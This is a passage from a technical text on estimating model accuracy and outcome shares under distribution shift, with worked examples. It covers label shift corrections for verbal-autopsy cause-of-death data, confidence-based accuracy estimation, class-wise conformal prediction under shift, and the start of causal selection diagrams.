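With three or more causes, the correction can fail even if the program treats every pair of causes differently.

| Program's answer | True cause A | True cause B | True cause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column is the average of the other two, so a community where half the deaths are from A and half from B produces the same predicted shares as one where every death is from C.

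Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that, for any set of classes, the true shares are identified if the classes' distributions of X are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Without this condition, two different sets of shares can fit the same data. A poor program can also create this problem by discarding symptoms that would have distinguished the causes.

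### Other ways to estimate the shares

Lipton, Wang and Smola developed the matrix correction for machine learning classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They later learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. The correction works even for a biased classifier, as long as the matrix is invertible.

Marco Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method in 2002 that uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts from the source shares, averages the predicted probabilities over the target cases to get new shares, adjusts every probability to those shares, and repeats. In the two-outcome example, the estimate starts at the source share of 50 percent, falls to 33, 26 and 23 percent, and approaches 20. Garg and colleagues show that this method gives the correct shares if the probabilities are calibrated and the confusion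 matrix is invertible. In their experiments, its mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of the matrix method's, because a matrix of predicted labels discards how confident each prediction was.

King and Lu replace the predicted causes with whole patterns of symptoms, so the matrix has a row for each pattern and they don't need to classify individual deaths. Their Chinese data had 56 yes-or-no symptoms, which allow more than 72 quadrillion patterns, so they solve the equation for many random subsets of symptoms and average the results.

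They also warn against correcting one cause at a time. Suppose a program labels 5 percent of injury deaths and 40 percent of pneumonia deaths as malaria. If the deaths not caused by malaria are half injury and half pneumonia, the false positive rate for malaria is 22.5 percent. In a community where they are 80 percent pneumonia and 20 percent injury, the rate is 33 percent, although both causes produce the same symptoms as before. The two-outcome formula would give the wrong malaria share there if it used the 22.5 percent rate. Broad categories have the same weakness. Pramanik and colleagues leave "other" causes out of the correction because the category covers different causes in the interviews than in the reference diagnoses.

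### From outcome shares to target risk

Once the outcome shares are known, any target average follows:

1. E_Q[h(X, Y)] = Σ_y Q(Y = y) E_Q[h(X, Y) given Y = y], by splitting the cases by outcome.
2. = Σ_y Q(Y = y) E_P[h(X, Y) given Y = y], by label shift.
3. = E_P[v(Y) h(X, Y)], where v(y) = Q(Y = y) / P(Y = y).

This is similar to the weighted formula for the lung cancer model, but the weights depend on the outcome instead of the covariates. Suppose half the source cases in the two-outcome example are true cases, compared with 20 percent in the target. True cases get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the rest get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The program is wrong for 15 percent of true cases and 10 percent of others, so its error rate in the source is 12.5 percent. Its error rate in the target is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.10 = 0.11, or 11 percent.

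An error in the estimated shares may matter little here. If the true share were 25 percent instead of 20, the error rate would be 11.25 percent instead of 11. When a model has the same average loss for every outcome, the target risk doesn't depend on the shares, so it is identified even if the shares are not. But for the program that flags 10 percent of everyone, the error rate could be anything from 10 to 90 percent if the shares are unknown.

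As with the earlier medical test, sensitivity and specificity carry over under label shift. AUC does too, but the share of flagged cases that are true cases changes, here from 89 percent in the source to 68 percent in the target. A case whose correct probability is 50 percent in the source has a probability of only 20 percent in the target. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, use the outcome weights to estimate how far a model's probabilities are from the outcome frequencies in the target.

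### No new outcomes

Label shift assumes that X and S are independent given Y, rather than that Y and S are independent given X. It also requires overlap in outcomes rather than covariates, so every outcome that occurs in the target must also occur in the source.

Overlap in X then follows. If a set of symptoms has probability zero in the source, it has probability zero for every cause found there. The target contains only those causes, and they produce the same symptoms, so the set has probability zero in the target too. The density ratio for X is

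w(x) = Σ_y v(y) P(Y = y given X = x),

which is an average of the outcome weights and can't exceed the largest of them. In the earlier example with 20 covariates, small differences multiplied into a weight of about 840. Under label shift, adding symptoms cannot produce weights larger than the biggest change in a cause's share.

A new outcome can bias the result without any sign of error. Suppose a cause absent from the source accounts for 10 percent of target deaths, and the program flags 60 percent of them. If the original condition's true share is 20 percent, the program flags 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 30 percent of deaths. The formula then estimates that share at about 27 percent instead of 20.

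### What unlabelled data can refute

If label shift holds, the target distribution of X must be a mixture of the distributions of X within each source class. The analyst can check this without target outcomes. In the two-outcome example, the flagged share must lie between 10 percent (no true cases) and 85 percent (only true cases). If the program flagged 5 percent of a large target sample, the formula would give a true share of about −7 percent, so label shift could not hold.

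Using more detail makes the check stricter. Suppose a program sorts cases into three bands.

| Band | True cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% |
| High | 70% | 10% |

Any mixture of the two groups has 20 percent of its cases in the medium band. If a target has 35 percent of its cases in that band, label shift does not hold, even if the shares in its low and high bands look plausible.

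A target that passes the check may still violate the assumption. If the true share were 30 percent and the program's sensitivity had fallen to 60 percent in the target, it would flag 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 25 percent of cases. That is the same share as before, so the formula would still give 20 percent.

Unlabelled data cannot refute covariate shift in this way. If the source covers the target distribution of X, Y could always depend on X in the target exactly as it does in the source. The data can only reveal that the source does not cover the target distribution. Some unlabelled data are compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, even though the two imply different target risks.

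Impossible shares can also arise by chance in small samples. The VA-Calibration software can handle them by mixing the estimated confusion matrix with that of a program that makes no errors. If the program flags 5 percent of cases, an equal mixture lowers the false positive rate from 10 to 5 percent and gives a true share of zero instead of −7 percent. Mixing stabilises the estimate but could hide evidence that the label shift assumption is false, so analysts should also look at the estimate without mixing.

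### Do causes produce the same symptoms everywhere?

Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*, think it likely that people who die of the same cause have similar symptoms in hospital and in the community. King and Lu give two reasons this might not be true. Doctors may make relatives more aware of certain symptoms, and hospitals may keep some patients alive long enough to develop symptoms they would not have had at home.

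King and Lu could test their method in Tanzania because 282 community deaths there had medically certified causes. They used the symptoms from those deaths, along with data from 1,261 hospital deaths, to estimate the share of community deaths due to each of 13 causes, then compared the estimates with the certified shares. Almost all the 95 percent intervals for the differences included zero. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only about 22 community deaths per cause on average, and the intervals were wide enough that moderate errors could have gone undetected.

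In the CHAMPS data, error rates differ between countries. One program, Expert Algorithm VA, recognised 31 percent of newborn infection deaths in Kenya but 6 percent in South Africa. The program ranks the possible causes of death, and it ranks infection low. Of 61 infection deaths that Pramanik and colleagues examined, 37 met the program's criteria for sepsis, but 35 of those also met the criteria for a higher-ranked cause, so the program assigned sepsis to only two. Its error rate therefore depends on which other conditions the babies had.

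Interviewing also differs. To recognise a death from lack of oxygen at birth, the program needs an answer about how long the baby took to cry. The program put some deaths from birth complications down to prematurity, and that answer was missing in 7 of 20 such cases in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa. Missing answers like these change the distribution of X given Y even if the disease is the same everywhere.

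Analysts could estimate a separate matrix for each country, but there are too few deaths. Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, had 570 newborn deaths from six countries, and three-quarters of the cells in their matrices contained six deaths or fewer. They start from a simple model in which a program either recognises the true cause i, with probability aᵢ, or picks some cause j with a fixed preference ρⱼ:

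P(Ŷ = i given Y = i) = aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)ρᵢ, and P(Ŷ = j given Y = i) = (1 − aᵢ)ρⱼ for j ≠ i.

With six causes, this has 11 free parameters instead of 30. If the program cannot recognise either of two causes (a = 0 for both), their columns are the same and the correction fails. The full model lets a country's error rates differ from the shared pattern where that country has enough data. In the 2026 analysis, its estimated error rates for newborn deaths were 34 to 38 percent closer to the observed rates than those of a model with one matrix for all countries. But the observed rates came from the data used to fit the models, and a more flexible model usually fits such data better.

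When sensitivity is low, small differences in error rates can greatly change the estimated share of deaths from a cause. Suppose a program recognises 30 percent of infection deaths and wrongly labels 10 percent of other deaths as infections. If it labels 20 percent of community deaths as infections, the estimated share is 50 percent. But if it recognises only 25 percent of infection deaths in the community, with the same 10 percent mislabelling rate, the true share is 67 percent.

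Nobody can check the 58 percent figure for Mozambique the way the Tanzanian estimates can be checked, because the community deaths have no reference diagnosis. An earlier analysis, *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, gave similar results, but it used the same surveillance programme and took its error rates from CHAMPS, so the agreement is weak evidence for label shift. Many deaths have several causes, and *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* extends the correction to records with more than one probable cause.

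### Outcome shares that shift by group

Pramanik and colleagues correct the figures for newborns and older children separately. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study the general form of this approach in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that the distribution of X given the outcome and the group A is the same in both domains, while the outcome shares may change by different amounts in different groups.

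In the following example, the two groups are equally large in both domains.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| True share in source | 40% | 10% |
| True share in target | 10% | 40% |
| Flagged in target | 13.5% | 36% |

Solving the equation in each group recovers the target shares of 10 and 40 percent, or 25 percent overall. Ignoring the groups and using the pooled source rates of 84 and 14 percent would give about 15 percent overall. The pooled rates are wrong for the target because most true cases in the source belong to group 1, while most in the target belong to group 2, where the program misses more of them.

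Asiaee and Aryan prove that the target error rate is identified as

Σₐ Q(A = a) [πₐ(1 − TPRₐ) + (1 − πₐ)FPRₐ],

where πₐ is the group's target share and TPRₐ and FPRₐ are its true and false positive rates. Here it is 16.75 percent, compared with 14.3 percent from the pooled calculation. To recover πₐ from the flagged share, the analyst needs to know each target case's group, and the two rates must differ within every group. Asiaee and Aryan created the shifts in their experiments by changing the groups' outcome shares, so the results support the method but don't show how often real shifts take this form.

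### Tilting models

A patient's age may affect the disease, while the disease affects the symptoms. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, therefore split the covariates into X₁, such as age, and X₂, such as symptoms. They assume that X₂ has the same distribution given Y and X₁ in both domains. For outcomes coded 0 or 1, they model the remaining change by exponential tilting:

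q(x, y) / p(x, y) = exp(α_y + β_y · x₁).

If both β₀ and β₁ are zero, this is ordinary label shift. If the parameters are the same for both outcomes, the ratio depends only on x₁, which is a form of covariate shift.

The analyst can estimate the density ratio of X from unlabelled data and g(x), the probability that Y = 1, from source data. At a fixed x₁, let a₀ and a₁ be the unknown ratios for the two outcomes. Then

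w(x) = a₀(1 − g(x)) + a₁g(x).

Suppose two sets of symptoms at the same age have g = 0.2 and g = 0.6, and are 1.2 and 1.6 times as common in the target as in the source. The equations 0.8a₀ + 0.2a₁ = 1.2 and 0.4a₀ + 0.6a₁ = 1.6 give a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 2. If symptoms gave no information about the outcome at that age, g would be the same for both sets, and there would be only one equation for two unknowns.

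Cheng and colleagues' identifying condition generalises this example. The source probability g(x) must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If X₁ has d components, g must also vary with X₂ at d + 1 values of X₁ that are not all on one line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. If X₁ is age alone, two different ages are enough. The analyst can check this condition in the source data and then estimate any target average by weighting each source case by exp(α_Y + β_Y · X₁).

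Unlabelled data can partly test the tilting model too. In the example, a third set of symptoms with g = 0.4 should be 1.4 times as common in the target. A very different ratio would contradict the model.

### A subpopulation missing from the source

Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, consider a source domain that lacks one combination of outcome and background. For example, the source might have photographs of landbirds over land and water, but of waterbirds only over land. The target has all four combinations, and its photographs are labeled with the background but not the type of bird. They assume that the images for each combination have the same distribution in both domains.

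If θ is the share of waterbirds among the target's water photographs, the probability that such a photograph x shows a landbird is

(1 − θ) p(x given landbird, water) / q(x given water).

The analyst can estimate both densities without photographs of waterbirds over water, and so needs only θ. Ying and colleagues estimate each combination's share of the target domain by matching distributions.

Stable image distributions alone do not determine θ, because the distribution of the missing combination is unknown. One sufficient extra condition is that some kind of water photograph never shows a waterbird. Suppose half of the landbirds photographed over water are perching on a branch, and 20 percent of all birds in the target's water photographs are perching. If waterbirds never perch, landbirds make up 40 percent of those photographs. But the same 20 percent would be perching if landbirds made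 up only 25 percent and 10 percent of waterbirds perched.

### Hidden variables and proxies

Sometimes the variable whose distribution shifts is missing from the data. Suppose an unrecorded factor U, such as poverty, affects both symptoms (X) and cause of death (Y). If poverty is more common in the target, the distributions of Y given X and of X given Y can both change, so neither covariate shift nor label shift holds. Proxies, recorded variables that carry information about U, can sometimes replace it.

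In 2024 Katherine Tsai and colleagues showed how to use proxies when there are several source domains with different distributions of U. Suppose U is either 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no proxy W, such as whether the family owns a radio, depends only on U. Among people with the same covariates, the average outcome and the share with W = 1 both change linearly with the share with U = 1, so plotting one against the other across domains gives a straight line.

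| | Share with W = 1 | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 30% | 0.22 |
| Source 2 | 60% | 0.34 |
| Target | 80% | 0.42 (calculated) |

The average outcome rises by 0.04 for every 10 percentage points, which gives 0.42 in the target. The same calculation with the model's loss in place of the outcome gives the target risk. It assumes that outcomes depend on X and U in the same way in every domain. It also requires that the proxy be more common for one value of U than the other, and that the two sources differ in their share of U. If U has more than two values, the analyst needs a more detailed proxy and more source domains.

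A 2023 method by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needs only one source domain and only X from the target. The source must contain proxies and a "concept", a recorded variable through which X is related to Y once U is known. The method assumes that U has a limited number of values, that only its distribution shifts, and that the recorded variables contain enough information to separate those values. The target distribution of X is then a mixture of the distributions of X for each value of U, and the analyst can solve for their shares as in the correction for causes of death.

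## The same data, two different accuracies: why an assumption is always needed

Covariate shift and label shift can both fit the same data but give different accuracies for a model in the target domain. Suppose half the patients at a source clinic have an infection. A rash appears in 90 percent of infected patients and 30 percent of the others. A model that predicts infection for every patient with a rash is right for 90 percent of infected patients and 70 percent of the others, so its accuracy is 80 percent. At the target clinic, 78 percent of patients have a rash, and nobody has tested them for the infection.

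Rashes could be more common there for at least two reasons. Family doctors may refer patients because of the rash, whatever its cause. The chance that a patient with a rash is infected then stays the same, which is called covariate shift. Or an outbreak may have infected more people, while the infection causes rashes as often as before, which is called label shift.

| At the target clinic | Covariate shift | Label shift |
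|---|---|---|
| Infected, among patients with a rash | 75% | 92.3% |
| Infected, among patients without a rash | 12.5% | 36.4% |
| Infected, overall | 61.25% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy | 77.75% | 86% |

If doctors refer patients for rashes, the shift is a covariate shift and the accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 0.7775, which is lower than at the source clinic. If there is an outbreak, the shift is a label shift. The infected share q then satisfies 0.78 = 0.90q + 0.30(1 − q), so q is 0.80 and the accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.86, which is higher than at the source clinic.

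Records from a million more untested patients would only confirm that 78 percent have a rash, which fits both explanations. Any method that relies on these data must give the same estimate in both cases. If it gives 81.9 percent, halfway between the two accuracies, it is about 4 points wrong either way. With no assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, since the model could be right about every patient or wrong about every patient.

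A few target labels would help the clinic tell covariate shift from label shift. Suppose it tests 50 randomly chosen patients with a rash. It should find about 12 or 13 uninfected patients under covariate shift and about 4 under label shift. If it concludes covariate shift when it finds eight or more, and label shift otherwise, it will be right more than 95 percent of the time, provided one of the two explanations is true.

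### Garg and colleagues' theorem

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that if a classifier could be any function of X, its target accuracy is identified if and only if the source distribution, the target distribution of X and the assumptions about the shift together determine Q(Y given X).

If the analyst knows the probability of each outcome at every x, they can calculate any classifier's accuracy in the target domain by averaging, over the target inputs, the probability that its prediction is correct.

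For the other direction, suppose the assumptions allow two worlds with different outcome probabilities, where the probability that Y = 1 is η(x) in one and η′(x) in the other. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts 0 wherever η is larger and 1 wherever η′ is larger. It is less accurate in the η world at every x where the probabilities differ, so its overall accuracy is lower in that world too. The available data are the same in both worlds, so they cannot determine the classifier's accuracy.

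At the target clinic, infection is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift, whether or not a patient has a rash. The classifier from the proof therefore predicts "not infected" for everyone. Its accuracy is 38.75 percent under covariate shift and 20 percent under label shift, a gap of 18.75 points.

Therefore, no method can correctly estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues conclude that any method that works must rely on some assumption about the shift, even if its authors never state it.

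### One given classifier may need less

The gap for the rash model was only 8.25 points, because its two parts have opposite signs. For a classifier g that predicts 0 or 1, the difference in accuracy between the two worlds is

E_Q[ (2g(X) − 1)(η(X) − η′(X)) ].

The factor 2g(X) − 1 is 1 where the model predicts infection and −1 elsewhere. Compared with covariate shift, label shift adds 13.5 points of accuracy among patients with a rash and removes 5.25 points among patients without one. If these amounts were equal, accuracy would be the same in both worlds even though the infection probabilities differed.

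The covariate shift and label shift assumptions give the same accuracy if the rash appears in 80 percent of infected patients and 20 percent of the others, and half the source patients are again infected. The model is then right for 80 percent of patients with a rash and 80 percent of those without, so under covariate shift its accuracy stays at 80 percent however common rashes become. It is also right for 80 percent of infected patients and 80 percent of the others, so under label shift its accuracy stays at 80 percent however common the infection becomes. An analyst who knows that one of the two assumptions holds can therefore report 80 percent without knowing which.

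The best predictor can still depend on which assumption is true. If 74 percent of target patients have a rash, the infection rate is 64.4 percent under covariate shift and 90 percent under label shift. Under label shift, even patients without a rash are more likely than not to be infected, so the best rule is to predict infection for everyone. Under covariate shift, the rash model is already the best rule. Garg and colleagues summarise their theorem by writing that identifying the accuracy is as hard as identifying the optimal predictor, which is true for arbitrary classifiers but not for the rash model.

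They also give an example in which X has a bell-shaped distribution in each class, with equal spread but different means. They state that the error under covariate shift differs from the error under label shift for every classifier. This claim is wrong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, the error under covariate shift minus the error under label shift is

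(b − a)(K₁ − K₀),

where a is the share of positive cases in the source and b is their share in the target under label shift. K₁ is the total, over all x where the model predicts 1, of

k(x) = p(x given Y = 0) × p(x given Y = 1) / p(x),

and K₀ is the total where it predicts 0. All three densities come from the source. For the original rash model this gives (0.8 − 0.5)(0.45 − 0.175) = 0.0825, which matches the gap in the table.

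The two errors are therefore equal whenever K₁ = K₀. Suppose the classes are equally common in the source, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts class 1 above a cut-off of 1. By symmetry K₁ = K₀, and the error is 15.9 percent under both assumptions for any mix of classes in the target. If the source classes are not equally common, some other cut-off makes K₁ equal K₀, because K₁ − K₀ changes continuously from positive to negative as the cut-off moves across the line. The theorem still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose accuracy differs between the two assumptions.

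### Assuming that some representation is stable

Machine learning researchers often assume that some unknown representation φ(X) has the same relation to the label in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation, a method for training models on several domains at once, is based on this assumption. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) examine how much this assumption helps with one source domain and one target domain. They suppose that a known set of candidate representations contains at least one with the following three properties.

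| Property of the representation | Data that can test it |
|---|---|
| It keeps everything needed to classify source cases as well as possible | Labelled source data |
| It places every target case close to some source case | Unlabelled target data |
| Source and target cases that it places close together have the same most likely label | Labelled target data |

An analyst who knew the right representation could classify target cases by copying the labels of nearby source cases, even if the source did not cover the target in the original covariates. But other candidate representations may pass the first two tests and fail the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that every learning method then fails for some target labelling consistent with the assumption and the unlabelled data. If every candidate that passes the first two tests also passes the third, source labels and unlabelled target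 data are enough.

In the earlier example of the square, vertical and horizontal position both pass the first two tests, but only vertical position passes the third. A single labelled case from the target domain would be enough to determine which to use.

With more candidates, the analyst can build a classifier for each from the source data and choose the one with the fewest errors on a labelled target sample. The number of target labels needed to get within ε of the lowest possible error grows with 1/ε² and with the complexity of the set of candidates. If each candidate keeps K of D covariates, this complexity is at most K log D. The assumption can therefore greatly reduce the number of target labels needed, even when some are still required.

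### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and the highest of these is the model's confidence in its prediction. A simple estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence over the target cases. If the confidence at each x equals the source probability that the prediction is right, this average equals the accuracy estimate that covariate shift gives. The rash model would then have a confidence of 0.75 for patients with a rash and 0.875 for the others, and its average confidence at the target clinic would be 77.75 percent.

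Neural networks are often overconfident, particularly on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues therefore propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to rank cases:

1. Take labelled source cases that the model was not trained on, and calculate its error rate and its confidence in each prediction.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
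3. Estimate the target error rate as the share of target cases with confidence below t.

For example, if the model gets 200 of 1,000 source cases wrong, t is set so that exactly 200 of those cases fall below it. If 310 of 1,000 target cases fall below t, the estimated accuracy is 69 percent. Garg and colleagues also use a version that replaces the highest probability with negative entropy, which reflects the model's probabilities for all the classes. They usually apply temperature scaling first, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on source data to make its probabilities more realistic.

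The model classifies some cases below the threshold correctly and some above it wrongly. Step 2 makes these two groups the same size in the source, so the method's errors cancel. The target estimate is right only if the two groups are also the same size in the target, which can't be checked without target labels. Suppose the model is correct on 90 of the 310 target cases below the threshold. If it is wrong on 90 cases above the threshold, the true error rate is 31 percent, as estimated. If it is wrong on 190, the true error rate is 41 percent.

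ATC's assumption differs from both covariate shift and label shift, and it produces a third estimate from the same data. ATC is meant for models with many levels of confidence, but we can apply it to the rash model by breaking ties at random. The model is wrong for 20 percent of source patients and is less confident about the 60 percent who have a rash, so ATC counts a third of those with a rash as errors. At the target clinic, 78 percent of patients have a rash. ATC again counts a third of them as errors, which is 26 percent of all patients, and estimates an accuracy of 74 percent.

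### Where ATC works and where it fails

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is accurate in a simple setting where a model relies partly on a misleading feature. In a version with round numbers, X is a pair (x, s). The value of x is spread evenly between 0 and 4 for positive cases and between −4 and 0 for negative cases. The value of s is either 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 90 percent of source cases. The model predicts the sign of x + s, and its confidence increases as x + s gets further from zero.

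When s matches the label, the model is always right and the distance is at least 1. When s does not match, the model is wrong in a quarter of cases. Mismatched cases make up 10 percent of the source data, so the source error rate is 2.5 percent. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 0.5, because a quarter of the mismatched cases and none of the matched cases fall below it. If s matches the label in only 40 percent of target cases, the true error rate is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15 percent, and ATC also estimates 15 percent. The estimate is correct because only the proportion of mismatched cases has changed.

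Now suppose x also has a narrower range in the target, from 0 to 1.2 for positive cases and from −1.2 to 0 for negative ones. The model gets 83 percent of mismatched cases wrong, but only 58 percent of mismatched cases fall below the threshold. The true accuracy is 50 percent, but ATC estimates 65 percent. Covariate shift and overlap both hold here, since the label always depends on x in the same way and the source covers the target. Weighting by the density ratio would therefore give the correct accuracy.

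ATC also fails whenever the outcomes change and the covariates do not. Its estimate depends on the target only through the distribution of X, so if that distribution is the same in both domains, ATC returns the source accuracy. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which random errors corrupt the target labels. If a model is right on every source case and 10 percent of target labels are wrong, its accuracy against the recorded labels is 90 percent, but ATC still estimates 100 percent. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports simulations of a change in outcomes alone in two domains. None of the warning measures changed, which is inevitable for any measure calculated from X alone.

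### How accurate the estimates have been

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images, product reviews and online comments, and its estimation errors were typically two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for some of the image results, and it uses the entropy version of ATC. The disagreement method trains two copies of a model and uses the share of cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

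| Target images | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificially corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar kinds of object | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Overlap fails in the last row because the model assigns objects to broad categories, and the target contains kinds of object that were absent from the source. ATC was still the best of the three, but its average error of 18 points is too large for most decisions.

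Later comparisons have been less favourable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested nine existing methods, including two versions of ATC, on 18 groups of shifted images. They also proposed FRAP, which combines the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and uses the result in place of the missing labels.

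| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, natural shift | Average of 18 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.0 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Disagreement | 25.1 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| ATC, confidence version | 10.3 | 12.0 | 8.5 |
| COTT | 13.8 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 12.4 | 2.1 | 6.5 |

COTT uses optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are. On average, ATC's error was about two-thirds that of average confidence, a much smaller advantage than in the 2022 experiments. On handwritten digits, the ranking also reversed. Average confidence was off by 2 points and ATC by 10, whereas Garg and colleagues had found average confidence off by about 15 points and the same version of ATC by about 2. The two teams used different networks, and Li and colleagues included networks saved partway through training, which may explain part of the difference.

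FRAP had the lowest average error but was the best method in only 6 of the 18 groups. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose to 8.1 points, about the same as ATC's. Most of FRAP's advantage over ATC therefore seems to come from what CLIP learned about images in training, which may not apply to an unusual target domain.

When some classes are rare in the training data, networks tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, so a single threshold suits neither. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give each predicted class its own threshold. Across 197 shifts in photographs and images of skin lesions, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. When only the two rarest classes remained in the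 target, class-specific versions of several methods were still wrong by an average of 22 points, compared with 27 for the original versions.

The paper describes the transfer of these thresholds to the target as an assumption and recommends checking it with a small labelled target sample after a severe shift. About 250 randomly chosen target labels are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80 percent to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, without any assumption about how the domains are related. An estimate based on the model's confidence scores can still help decide when to collect such a sample.

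Benchmarks can only show how a method performs on the kinds of shift they contain. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that LEAP, a method based on solving linear equations, had done well under label shift, but that nobody had tested it under covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that most research on estimating performance without outcome data makes strong assumptions about the source of the change, although population changes and data faults can occur together.

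### Prediction sets that work for every class

The same problem affects conformal prediction sets when users want a guarantee for each class, not only on average. Class-wise coverage means that, for cases of every class, the sets contain the true class at least 90 percent of the time. The usual method gives each class its own cut-off, based on how well the model's predictions fit source cases of that class. This works under label shift, because the features of cases in each class have the same distribution in both domains.

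Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that source labels and unlabelled target data cannot, in general, determine the right cut-offs. Suppose that 10 percent of target cases look unusual and another 10 percent are ordinary-looking cases of class c. In one world, none of the unusual cases belong to c, while in the other they all do and make up half of the class. To cover 90 percent of class c in the second world, the sets must include c for at least 80 percent of the unusual cases. In the first world, these inclusions are unnecessary and add an average of 0.08 labels per set.

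An analyst without target labels can still guarantee coverage by putting every class in every prediction set, but such sets are useless. Guaranteeing coverage with small sets requires the missing information.

Han and colleagues compared a single cut-off with a separate cut-off for each class, calculating both from source data and aiming for 90 percent coverage.

| Shift | Overall coverage, single cut-off | Weakest class, single cut-off | Weakest class, separate cut-offs | Average set size, single and separate |
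|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects, clip art to photographs | 98% | 19% | 86% | 1.6 and 3.3 |
| Varied objects, sketches to photographs | 97% | 46% | 62% | 4.9 and 13.9 |
| Human actions, new people | 88% | 70% | 77% | 3.9 and 4.7 |
| Human actions, different dataset and sensor | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The overall figure can be very misleading. In the first row, the sets contained the true class 98 percent of the time overall but only 19 percent of the time for the weakest class. Separate cut-offs helped greatly in that case but did almost nothing when the sensor changed. For the sketches, they raised coverage for the weakest class but lowered average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes from 87 to 78 percent. An analyst with only the source cut-offs could not have known which of these results to expect.

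The remedy Han and colleagues propose is an audit, in which someone labels a sample of target cases from every class. For each class, the method picks a cut-off high enough to cover 90 percent of cases with high confidence. If the sample is too small, even its highest score may be too low. The chance that all m sampled cases fall within the lowest 90 percent of scores is 0.9^m. To be 95 percent confident about all K classes at once, the method requires

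0.9^m ≤ 0.05 / (2K),

and includes the class in every set if this condition fails. With 60 classes, m must be at least 74, or 4,440 labels in total. The number per class grows slowly, from 36 for a single class to 91 for 345 classes.

These are the smallest samples that allow any useful cut-off, and the sets they produce are still large. In the experiment with 60 human actions, the sets built from 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those from a simpler method that used the same labels without the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. Han and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per class to find every cut-off to within ε grows in proportion to (log K)/ε², so halving the permitted error requires four times as many labels.

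Rare classes require even more labels if the auditor cannot choose cases by class. When a class makes up 0.5 percent of the target, the auditor must label about 14,800 randomly chosen cases, on average, to find 74 examples of it.

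## Selling in a new country: deciding from a causal diagram

The right estimate at the target clinic depended on why rashes were more common there, which could not be determined from the patient records. With a causal diagram, an analyst can express such reasons as assumptions about which parts of a process may differ between domains. The analyst can then work out which quantities carry over to the target domain and what to measure there.

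*From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) describes an online shop that plans to sell in another country. At home, the shop knows each customer's age (W), whether the customer saw a particular advertisement (X) and whether the customer bought the product (Y). Age affects both which advertisement the shop displays and how likely the customer is to buy. The shop wants to know what share of the people who see the advertisement in the new country will buy the product.

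### Selection diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The shop's diagram has three arrows: W → X, W → Y and X → Y. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it and from unrecorded influences. The diagram leaves the form of the rule open. A dashed two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unrecorded cause. The shop's diagram has none, so its data split into one factor for each mechanism:

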